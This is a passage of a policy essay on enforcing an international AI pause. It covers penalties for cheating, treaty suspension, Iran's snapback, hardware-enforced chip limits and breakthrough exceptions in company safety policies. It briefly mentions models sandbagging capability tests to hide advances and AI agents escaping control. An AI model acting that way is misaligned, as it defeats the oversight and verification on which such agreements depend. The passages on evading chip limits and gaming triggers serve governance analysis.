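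Restoring the old balance is also a weak deterrent, because a cheat gains if it escapes detection and loses nothing if it is caught. For example, Gan's payoffs give the follower 2.5 for complying and 3.2 for an unanswered breakout. If a follower caught cheating merely returns to the shared pause, it still gets 2.5, so only certain detection would remove the temptation. If the response instead cancels the gain and leaves the follower F worse off than if it had complied, cheating has no expected advantage once the probability of timely detection reaches 0.7/(0.7 + F).

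| Cost to a caught cheat (F) | Detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 1.5 (a race) | 32% |
| 3 | 19% |

A response can deter cheating without starting a race. At the start of Gan's pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for catches about 49 percent of attempts to cheat in time, so a penalty of 0.74 is enough to deter cheating. By month 12, the same monitoring catches only 38 percent, even if the response is immediate, so the penalty has to be 1.14.

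Iklé also thought a country harmed by cheating had to show that it would accept a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking sharper military competition. Similarly, in an AI pause, the threat to restart development deters cheating only if the government making it would rather race than keep waiting.

### What the law allows after a material breach

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, by repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the government in the month-12 example could show such a breach, it could therefore suspend the limit on training runs but keep inspections and the incident channel. During a suspension, both parties must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return to force.

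In a treaty with many members, a country especially affected by a breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example of the second case, and an AI pause would probably qualify too.

The convention's ordinary procedure takes longer than the 52 days available in month 12. The injured party must give its reasons in writing and normally allow at least three months for objections, although it can act sooner in cases of special urgency. An AI agreement should therefore set its own deadlines, as the convention permits.

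A government can also respond too early. In May 1992 Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending their 1977 treaty on dams along the Danube, because Czechoslovakia was unilaterally building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the notice was premature, since Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October. If a government suspended an AI pause because its rival had built a suspicious data centre but had not yet trained anything there, the suspension could be ruled premature for the same reason. Drafters who want parties to be able to respond to such preparations need to write an agreement that forbids them.

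Besides suspending a treaty, a state may respond to another state's illegal act with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply, may not use force, and must end the countermeasures once the violator complies.

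### A response in six steps

The table applies these principles to the month-12 example. The percentages are estimated probabilities of a violation, and both they and the times are illustrative. The thresholds for relaxation and suspension depend on how much each would lose if the allegation is false. If a limited relaxation loses 0.3 when the allegation is false and gains 0.2 when it is true, it is worthwhile above 60 percent. If suspension loses 1.0 when the allegation is false, compared with 1.5 for leaving, because the pause can resume, its threshold is 71 percent instead of 79.

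| Step | Evidence required | Time | How to reverse it | How the rival may misread it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One stated piece of evidence | Answer by day 5 | Close the query | A search for secrets |
| Added monitoring | 15%, or no proper answer | Begins by day 6, with results by day 20 | Remove the extra inspectors and sensors | Spying, or choosing targets for sabotage |
| Matched relaxation of limits | 60%, or proven obstruction | Begins on day 20 | Stop the extra work and seal its results | The start of a breakout |
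| Economic measures | 60%, or proven obstruction | Ordered on day 20, with effects over weeks or months | Resume deliveries and trade | A pretext for holding back its economy |
| Suspension of the main limits | 71% | Begins on day 30, plus 20 days to restart laboratories | Stop again and let inspectors confirm it | Exit under another name |
| Exit | 79% | Months of notice | Negotiate a new agreement | Proof that the accuser always meant to race |

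The injured government should be able to skip steps. If inspectors found a huge forbidden training run on day 6, waiting for the next two weeks of monitoring would make no sense. The agreement should also count small violations together, so that a government can't avoid a serious response by keeping each one just below the level that triggers it.

MIRI's Article XI includes several responses short of withdrawal. Once the Executive Council confirms a violation, it may order more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But more monitoring would be most useful before a violation is confirmed, when it can still clear an innocent country.

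The matched relaxation is the hardest step to design, because the injured party has to choose which of its obligations to relax in response. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending Russia most of its notices and data and barred Russian inspectors. It called these countermeasures proportionate and reversible. Russia did not resume participation before the treaty expired in February 2026, although both governments had said they would keep to the main limits. Withholding information removed an advantage that Russia would otherwise have kept, but it also made it harder for each side to judge the other's forces. In an AI pause, the injured party should relax a limit on its own work and leave the monitoring in place.

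Matching can also escalate through honest mistakes. Suppose a country trains a model with 3 units of computing power above the limit, and each side overestimates the other's excess by half and matches its estimate. The successive responses grow to 4.5, 6.75 and just over 10 units. If each side instead matches only 60 percent of its estimate, the responses shrink to 2.7, 2.43 and about 2.2 units. This weaker response does less to offset a real violation, so a government would need economic measures to make up the difference.

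Iran tried gradual relaxation after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. From May 2019 it announced a reduction in its commitments roughly every 60 days and said it would reverse each one if it received the economic benefits it had been promised. It exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile, enriched uranium to a higher level, and then worked on more advanced centrifuges. The steps did not restore the benefits. Iran could have shipped the uranium abroad, but it couldn't give back what its engineers had learned from the centrifuges. Parties relaxing an AI agreement face the same problem, so they should prefer extra computing for approved safety work, or a training run whose results inspectors can seal, to research that produces new methods.

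Sanctions have sometimes worked. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping persuade North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. But governments that feel safe may not join them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT, for instance, showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance. In an AI pause, stopping deliveries of new chips would be quicker than freezing a whole economy and more relevant to the offence, though it would not affect the chips a cheat already has.

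Suspension should expire after a fixed period unless the injured party renews it with evidence. This gives both sides a date for returning to the pause, which leaving the agreement would not.

### The safeguards of 1963

A threat to suspend limits is credible only if the laboratories can start again quickly. The United States learned this when it took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did so in 1961.

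When the Senate considered the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards. The United States would keep testing vigorously underground, maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. President Kennedy accepted the safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

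The safeguards let military leaders support a treaty they feared would collapse, but they also hindered disarmament. The United States carried out about 700 more tests underground before it stopped in 1992, so the safeguards limited the damage from a Soviet breakout partly by limiting how much the treaty restrained anyone. Their role in deterring a breakout is less clear, because the Soviet Union could also test underground and had its own reasons to keep the treaty.

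A restraint agreement could provide for responses short of leaving. Laboratories could employ their researchers on permitted safety work, keep a tested plan for restarting, maintain idle clusters in working order, and pay for better monitoring. A quick restart matters more as the pause goes on. By month 18, when only six days are left for the whole response, a laboratory that needs 20 days to restart cannot respond in time.

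A rival has more reason to fear this readiness than Moscow had in 1963, because other countries can detect an atmospheric test within days, whereas a cluster kept ready for a lawful restart could begin forbidden research with no outward sign, using the same staff, chips and plans. The government that is behind would also notice that readiness helps the leader most, since the leader has the better model to restart from.

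The two governments could reduce this suspicion by agreeing on how ready each may be to restart. They might set a minimum restart time of, say, ten days, announce practice restarts in advance, and run them only on permitted tasks. Each could also keep its most capable model under a seal. A government could still break its seal, but doing so would immediately alert the other.

### Iran's snapback

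The Iran deal contained a penalty that Iran's friends on the UN Security Council could not block. Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, if a participant reported serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The deal also laid out a dispute procedure to use beforehand.

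| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A commission of the deal's participants considers the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory panel, or both consider it | 15 days |
| The commission considers the panel's opinion | 5 days |
| The Security Council can vote to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days |

The whole procedure takes 65 days, nearly two weeks more than the government in the month-12 example has.

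The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Most members of the Security Council replied that the United States had given up the right to do so when it left, and the attempt failed. A government that leaves an agreement may therefore lose the agreement's means of punishing a violator.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the 2015 nuclear deal's limits, Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but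 the Europeans did not think this was enough. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

The snapback worked as designed, returning the sanctions on schedule even though two permanent members objected. The threat of it probably also helped produce the Cairo agreement. But the snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. At the end of 2025 inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

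Two features of the design made the outcome worse. The right to use the snapback expired on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then or lose it, whatever the state of the talks. And all the sanctions returned together, which left the three governments little more to threaten at the UN. An AI agreement could keep the reversed vote but restore penalties in stages. Chip deliveries might stop after 15 days unless a council voted to continue them, with wider trade measures following a month later. The agreement would also need a rule on who may start this process, or a government could use the penalty in ordinary trade disputes.

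### Proposals to destroy or sabotage a rival's AI

Some proposals rely on much more drastic responses. Under Plan A, American companies would put nearly all their data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, with messages coming from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres. According to 80,000 Hours, the foreign sites are meant to let a country do this without bloodshed.

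*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here, the country enforcing the deal would have to strike first, and it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s these would make up most of both economies.

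China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A it has 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040, and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also keeps older chips in storage that its rival can't destroy. China has 8 percent of these chips and the United States has 80 percent. Enforcing the deal would destroy the data centres and leave only the stored chips, so China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. A cheating laboratory might also copy its model and methods elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed.

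*Dry tinder* suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm, which Friedman already worries about with such exposed sites.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a government might use the power for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. China, for example, might decide that its economy depends less on AI chips than its rival's does, and that it would gain if both countries lost them. The "continue" messages could provide part of the dispute procedure that the critique says Plan A lacks. A government could withhold the messages from 5 percent of its rival's chips for a week, which would be costly but reversible. The procedure would still need rules to stop governments from doing this in every trade dispute.

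MIRI's Article XII has more intermediate steps. A country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may restrict trade, freeze assets, ban travel or appeal to the Security Council. It may use cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. It must then state its reasons publicly, limit harm to others, and stop when the dangerous work stops. The Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

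The argument for Article XII is that a government that fears for its survival may attack even if a treaty forbids it, so it is better to agree in advance on limits to such an attack. But authorising force could make it easier to justify an attack based on false evidence. A review afterwards would not restore a destroyed data centre or stop a war, and the two-member Council could deadlock over the review. The ordinary law of countermeasures also does not permit force, and a country outside the agreement has not consented to the exception.

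Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, needs no agreement. Its proponents expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, striking its data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers already deter each other this way. If sabotage during a pause set a secret project back by two months, the government in month 12 would have about 112 days to respond instead of 52.

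Secret sabotage is a poor way to send a warning, because a laboratory whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. If that laboratory was cheating, it then learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. If an innocent laboratory discovers the intrusion, its government will see an attack during a supposed pause. The government might even suspect that an AI agent had escaped by accident, as happened several times in 2026. MAIM also depends on governments recognising a bid for dominance early enough, and the breakthrough reports of recent years suggest that governments could easily be wrong.

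James Fearon, in Perry World House's collection, argues that human-level AI will not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. If he is right, a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's laboratory would remain extremely dangerous. It would also be less necessary, because a government that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack on itself. Supporters of sabotage would answer that nuclear weapons cannot deter an AI that escapes everyone's control. That argument supports stopping reckless development more than it supports preventing a rival's lead.

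### Limits enforced by monitoring or built into chips

An agreement could also try to make cheating impossible instead of punishing it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a security processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it can do. They distinguish agreements that use these processors only to verify compliance from those that build the limits into the chips.

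Monitoring may make an agreement more stable than built-in rules do, although built-in rules seem safer. If monitors find a violation, the injured country can respond at once because its own chips can still run freely. Built-in rules would keep restricting the honest country even after its rival had escaped them. Aarne and Petrie list several ways to escape, including tampering with the processors that enforce the rules and secretly making chips without those processors. They also discuss requiring several approvers to agree before the rules change, as protection against abuse, but a cheating country that was one of the approvers could refuse to release the country it had cheated.

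In the earlier stag hunt, a government needed to be 50 percent confident that its rival would restrain itself in order to stay in the agreement. Being able to catch up quickly lowered that threshold to 33 percent. Locked chips could raise it. If they reduced a government's payoff from restraining itself while its rival does not from 1 point to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 60 percent.

The argument assumes that monitoring works and that governments trust it equally under both systems. If built-in rules made cheating much harder, they could raise a government's confidence in its rival from, say, 45 percent to 75 percent, which would more than make up for the higher threshold. The rules are most useful when nearly all capable chips contain them, and least useful when a rival might have a large hidden stock of chips without them. Drafters could combine the two systems by having the rules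 lapse unless both governments renew them every few weeks, so neither could lock the other in for longer than one renewal period. At month 12, a renewal period of 30 days could use up more than half of the 52 days available, while one of seven days would leave at least 45.

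## Who decides that a breakthrough justifies an exception

Built-in limits on chips can still bind an honest country after its rival has evaded them, so drafters will want a lawful way to lift them for that country. A breakthrough exception provides one, but its effect depends on who may declare that the rival has advanced. If the government in the month-12 example can declare this alone, it can restart its laboratories as soon as it believes the report, and the agreement's rules of evidence no longer bind it. If the accused government has to agree, it will probably block the exception whenever the report is true.

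### Exceptions in company policies

AI companies have written several exceptions of this kind into their own policies. In the oldest, part of its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would judge both the odds and the rival's values, and the Charter names nobody to check its judgement. An executive who wanted to keep racing could therefore justify it by doubting that the rival was safety-conscious.

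OpenAI may no longer consider itself bound by this promise. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company dropped it in April 2026, when Altman (2026) set out a new list in *Our principles*. The list does not include the promise, but it does not mention the Charter either, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. Altman now expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. If the new list replaced the Charter, dropping the Charter's best-known promise without comment was not transparent.

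The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a more conventional exception. The framework requires safeguards for models whose dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement, reach either of two levels, High or Critical. OpenAI may adjust these safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

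The exception therefore applies only if the rival is both ahead and careless. A government relying on such a clause in month 12 would have to find out both what a secret laboratory had built and what precautions it was taking.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree that OpenAI's confirmation was rigorous. The lower safeguards have no expiry date, although OpenAI promises to review the whole framework at least once a year.

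Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI invoking the exception. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless release by another company could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to make the announcement that the exception requires.

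The duty to stay more careful than the rival is a good idea, but it depends on accurate information about the rival's safeguards. Suppose two companies follow this rule, both have safeguards that score 10 on some scale, and each underestimates the other's by 2. The first thinks its rival is at 8 and lowers its own safeguards to 9. The rival thinks the first is now at 7 and drops to 8, and the first responds by dropping to 7. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful company. An outside check on how the companies apply the word "rigorously" would help prevent this.

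OpenAI has been revising these arrangements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it does not appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes an arrangement in which safety decisions may go to the advisory group, overseen by a board committee, which could reduce the chief executive's control. Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not name a body to judge when a system had crossed one.

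Anthropic has widened its exceptions over time. Its first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But by then a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

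In February 2026 Anthropic went further, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the policy's most significant yet. It dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not match them. The insider also accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself.

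Anthropic once had to claim an exception to continue, but now it has to stop only if it concludes that it is well ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A restraint agreement that required a country to stop only if it thought it was well ahead would no longer bind the leading country once that country believed the month-12 report, because a government that thinks its rival has self-improving AI no longer thinks it has a comfortable lead.

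The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser still. Google's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, so Google could decline to adopt them even without a rival's breakthrough or proof of misconduct.

### Exceptions that states judge for themselves

The arms treaties from which MIRI borrowed its withdrawal clause let each state judge for itself whether it may withdraw. Under Article X of the NPT, a state may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe the events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, but no one can reject its explanation. When North Korea gave notice in 1993, the treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and Russia, publicly questioned whether its reasons qualified, but their statement had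 no legal effect on the withdrawal.

The World Trade Organization's rules have a similar exception, and WTO panels have refused to leave its use entirely to governments. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods passing through Russia ruled that a panel can determine whether an emergency exists. The government then judges which response is necessary, as long as it acts in good faith and the response is plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because the situation between it and Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

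The United States lost on the same point in December 2022, when panels ruled that its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium were not a response to the required kind of emergency. It replied that the WTO has no authority to review a member's national security decisions, and kept the tariffs. It also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges, so the rulings never took effect.

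An AI agreement could still divide the decision as in the Russian case, with outside experts deciding whether a breakthrough had happened and the worried government deciding whether it needed to respond. But the process would have to be faster. The Russian case took two and a half years from complaint to ruling, and China's complaint about the steel tariffs took more than four and a half.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Who is told | Expiry |
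|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Typically a better-than-even chance within two years | The rival, through a case-by-case agreement | None stated |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A rival has High or Critical AI without comparable safeguards | Chief executive, though the board may reverse it | "Rigorous" confirmation | The public | None, but yearly review |
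| Anthropic's policy, 2024–25 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | No set standard | The public and the US government | None stated |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic has no significant lead | Anthropic | Its own assessment | The public, in risk reports that Anthropic may redact | If Anthropic regains its lead |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Other developers lack similar safeguards | Google | No set standard | Governments, if a model seriously threatens public safety | None stated |
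| NPT, Article X | Extraordinary events jeopardise supreme interests | The withdrawing state | Its own statement of the events | All parties and the Security Council | None, because the state leaves |
| GATT, Article XXI | War or another emergency, among other grounds | The state, with panels reviewing whether the emergency exists | Facts that a panel can examine | Other members, as far as possible | None |

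### Why using an exception should cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, 2001) explains when exceptions help an agreement. Governments that sign a trade deal can't foresee when a domestic industry will demand protection. If the deal has no exception, a government under severe pressure will break it or leave. If using the exception carries no penalty, governments will use it whenever that is convenient, and cooperation will collapse. An exception with a penalty avoids both outcomes. A government under real pressure accepts the penalty, departs from the rules for a while and returns. Its willingness to accept the penalty suggests that it values the agreement and means to come back.

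American steel tariffs allow a rough comparison between an exception with strict limits and penalties and one with fewer. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs under the WTO's safeguard rules, which limit how long such tariffs last and can entitle injured exporters to compensation or retaliation. The WTO ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted them in December 2003. President Trump justified his 2018 tariffs on national security grounds. Several governments retaliated anyway, but he kept the tariffs, and in 2025 he raised the rate on steel to 50 percent. The two presidents also differed in how much they liked tariffs, so the limits and penalties explain only part of why Bush lifted his tariffs and Trump kept his.

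A small example shows how much a government should have to give up to use the exception. Suppose a government in an AI pause would gain 0.7 from using the exception in an ordinary year, the same as the gain from an unanswered breakout in Gan's payoffs, and 2.0 in a real emergency. Leaving the agreement would bring the same immediate gain but lose it 1.5 the next year, the difference between a shared pause and a race. The pause has only that one year left to run. The table compares each choice with complying.

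| Price of the exception | Using it in an ordinary year | Using it in an emergency | Leaving in an emergency | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +0.5 | Uses it every year |
| 1.0 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 | Uses it only in emergencies |
| 1.8 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | Complies until an emergency, then leaves |

The price of using the exception works if it is between 0.7 and 1.5. Below 0.7, both governments use the exception every year and end up in a race. Above 1.5, a government in an emergency would rather leave the agreement.

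This range is narrower for AI than for trade, because a laboratory keeps what it learned during an exception. If that knowledge is worth a further 0.8, the ordinary gain rises to 1.5 and the range disappears. Any price high enough to prevent abuse would then make governments leave the agreement in an emergency. The exception, like a matched relaxation, should therefore cover only work that leaves little lasting advantage.

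Public acknowledgement, the main penalty in OpenAI's clause, is probably too weak to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. An AI agreement could require a government that uses the exception to surrender some of its chips or admit extra inspectors. Forfeiting chips already deposited in a third country would be the easiest penalty to enforce, because the government would have handed them over before the dispute began.

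### Unilateral decision

If each government decides for itself, governments can't deadlock over the decision and the exception can apply the same day. This speed is valuable late in a pause, when only days remain for a response. But domestic groups can easily sway the decision, since the owners of idle laboratories, or an intelligence agency with a reputation to defend, have to persuade only one government. A government can also easily invoke the exception in bad faith, because nobody else can tell whether it believes the report of a breakthrough or is using it as a pretext.

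Honest governments will make mistakes too. Suppose each of two governments has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the exception applies. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 10 percent in one year and 40 percent over five. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most mistaken judgement tends to decide for everyone. A penalty for invoking the exception discourages pretexts but does little to stop a government that is sincerely wrong.

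### Joint decision

Requiring both governments to agree almost eliminates these mistakes. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong in the same year is only 0.25 percent. Domestic lobbies would also have to capture both governments to win an exception.

Joint decisions can deadlock, because a government that has cheated will not vote to release the other from its obligations. It can also delay by asking for more evidence, or demand lower tariffs or access to chips in return for its consent. Taking away the accused government's vote does not help in a two-country agreement, because the accuser then decides alone. Joint decision works much better when an advance threatens both governments equally, such as one made by an outsider, than when one government accuses the other.

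### Certification by a technical body

A neutral technical body could certify that the breakthrough had happened, and the agreement would then release the worried government. Suppose the body has nine members, with three named by each rival and three chosen from elsewhere. If certification takes five votes and each rival's members support their own government, the worried government needs two of the three outsiders. An odd number of members and a ban on abstaining would prevent a tie.

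Anyone trying to capture the body would therefore focus mainly on the choice of the three outsiders. The governments could approve a long list of candidates before any dispute and draw three names by lot when a dispute begins. OpenAI's advisory group is a poor model because the leaders it advises appoint its members for one-year terms, decide whether to reappoint them, and can act without them. Members of an international body should serve a single term of more than one year, and neither government should be able to remove them on its own.

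Delay is harder to prevent. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report took 52 days with the company's cooperation, so a body that gained access to the laboratory only after an accusation would probably take too long. The body would need inspectors already on site and a fixed deadline. A guilty government could still withhold records until the deadline passed, and an accuser could submit only the evidence that supported its case. The agreement should let the body treat missing records as evidence against whoever withheld them.

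### Automatic trigger

An exception could also apply automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when a training run exceeds a set number of operations. Nobody votes, so there is no deadlock, and the only delay comes from measuring. But anyone who controls the measurements, or who persuaded the drafters to set a threshold that suits them, has gained control of the decision in advance.

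Anthropic adopted a simple automatic limit on itself in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on later ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Outsiders who knew the dates and could see how Anthropic used the model could check compliance without judging how dangerous the model was. However, Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier.

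Capability tests are much easier to game than dates. GPT-6 Astra scored above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and below it with another, so a trigger set at 90 percent would have depended on which harness the agreement specified. A company could publish the higher score to end the pause, or hide an advance by splitting a training run into pieces or submitting a weakened model. The model itself might also underperform, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. The framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of such a model's capability. That would catch more hidden advances, but it would also mistakenly release rivals from their limits more often.

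### Combining the designs

The framework sensibly combines measurement with judgement. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and when a model crosses one, the advisory group can order a deeper investigation before it decides whether the model is dangerous. An agreement between governments could similarly use an automatic trigger only to open a case. A technical body would then have 20 days to certify the facts, and the worried government would decide whether to use the exception. Restarting the laboratories would take another 20 days, for a total of 40 of the 52 days available in month 12.

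If the body missed its deadline, the government could use the exception without a certificate, but at a higher price. In the example above, the price might be 0.8 with a certificate and 1.4 without one. Both are high enough to deter governments from using the exception in an ordinary year, but low enough that a government in an emergency would rather pay than leave the agreement. The exception would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the body certified that the rival still had its advantage.

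### The dispute over continual learning

Plan A describes an imagined dispute in 2031 over whether to ban models that learn on the job. The dispute concerns a new prohibition rather than an exception to an old one, but someone still has to decide whether an advance changes the rules. Both sides have good arguments. Such a model would have huge economic value, but it could also gain new abilities after release, and developers' safety cases, the documents in which they argue that a model is safe, depend on studying it before release. The method would also help any covert project. The American and Chinese presidents settle the dispute by shouting and bargaining. In the scenario, governments ban a practice when most nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

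The critique *AI 2040* contrasts this with the WTO, whose dispute system is supposed to produce outcomes other than those power alone would dictate. The steel rulings show that the system works only while powerful members accept it. The criticism still has force, because WTO members at least knew before a dispute what the panels would examine and what the losing side was supposed to do.

One of Plan A's defenders replied that the team would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, and might work on one later. The critic answered that the lack of a procedure would discourage governments from signing, since each would put its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would end. The critic also doubts that the omission is an accident, because a procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would readily give other countries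 the deciding vote.

Rosendorff and Milner's theory suggests a partial answer. When governments sign, they do not know which of them will need the exception. If a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031, the Americans may object, but the roles could be reversed in the next dispute. That uncertainty gives both governments a reason to accept a neutral procedure in advance, though a weaker one if either expects to make nearly all the breakthroughs.

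The two governments could also give outsiders a limited role instead of a deciding vote. A technical body could determine whether tests done before release are still reliable for a model that keeps learning, but the presidents would still have to bargain over how much economic value is worth giving up for safety.

The two presidents' bargaining would depend heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. China can get its way by waiting if continual learning stays legal until both accept a ban, and the United States can do the same if it is forbidden until both permit it. The agreement could instead base the default on the technical finding, so that the method is forbidden if existing safety cases no longer hold and permitted if they do. Either president could then offer concessions in exchange for a different outcome, but neither would gain simply by refusing to agree.

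## Breakthroughs by outsiders and open-weight releases

Suppose the month-12 report concerns a laboratory in a third country that never joined the pause. Nobody has broken the agreement, so there is nothing to punish, and neither participant has a right to inspect the laboratory. The two governments share a worry, which should make it easier to decide together, but each may fear that the other will use the news as an excuse to restart first.

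Some critics of the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed treaty think non-signatories would defeat it. The team replies that participants would probably try to sabotage an outsider's attempt at superintelligence, but might abandon the limits and join the race if they doubted that they could stop it.

### States, companies and published models

Participants can negotiate with an outside state's government and offer or withhold things it wants. Even if the state has no dangerous project, participants have to monitor it and may suspect each other of moving secret research there.

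A company in a country that has not joined may still depend on participants for chips, cloud computing, customers and staff. MIRI's team points out that such a company could profit hugely from approaching superintelligence but would not pay for the damage if it lost control. It could also undercut companies that obey the limits, and those companies would then lobby their own governments against joining.

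An open-weight model leaves participants with nobody to bargain with, because its developer no longer controls the copies.

| Source of the advance | Who can negotiate | What participants can withhold | What is left if the work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside state | Its government | Trade, chips, technical help | Models and knowledge that the state controls |
| Outside company | The company and its host government | Customers, chips, cloud computing | Models and knowledge that the company controls |
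| Published model | Nobody who controls the copies | Chips for running or improving it | Copies that anyone can use |

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

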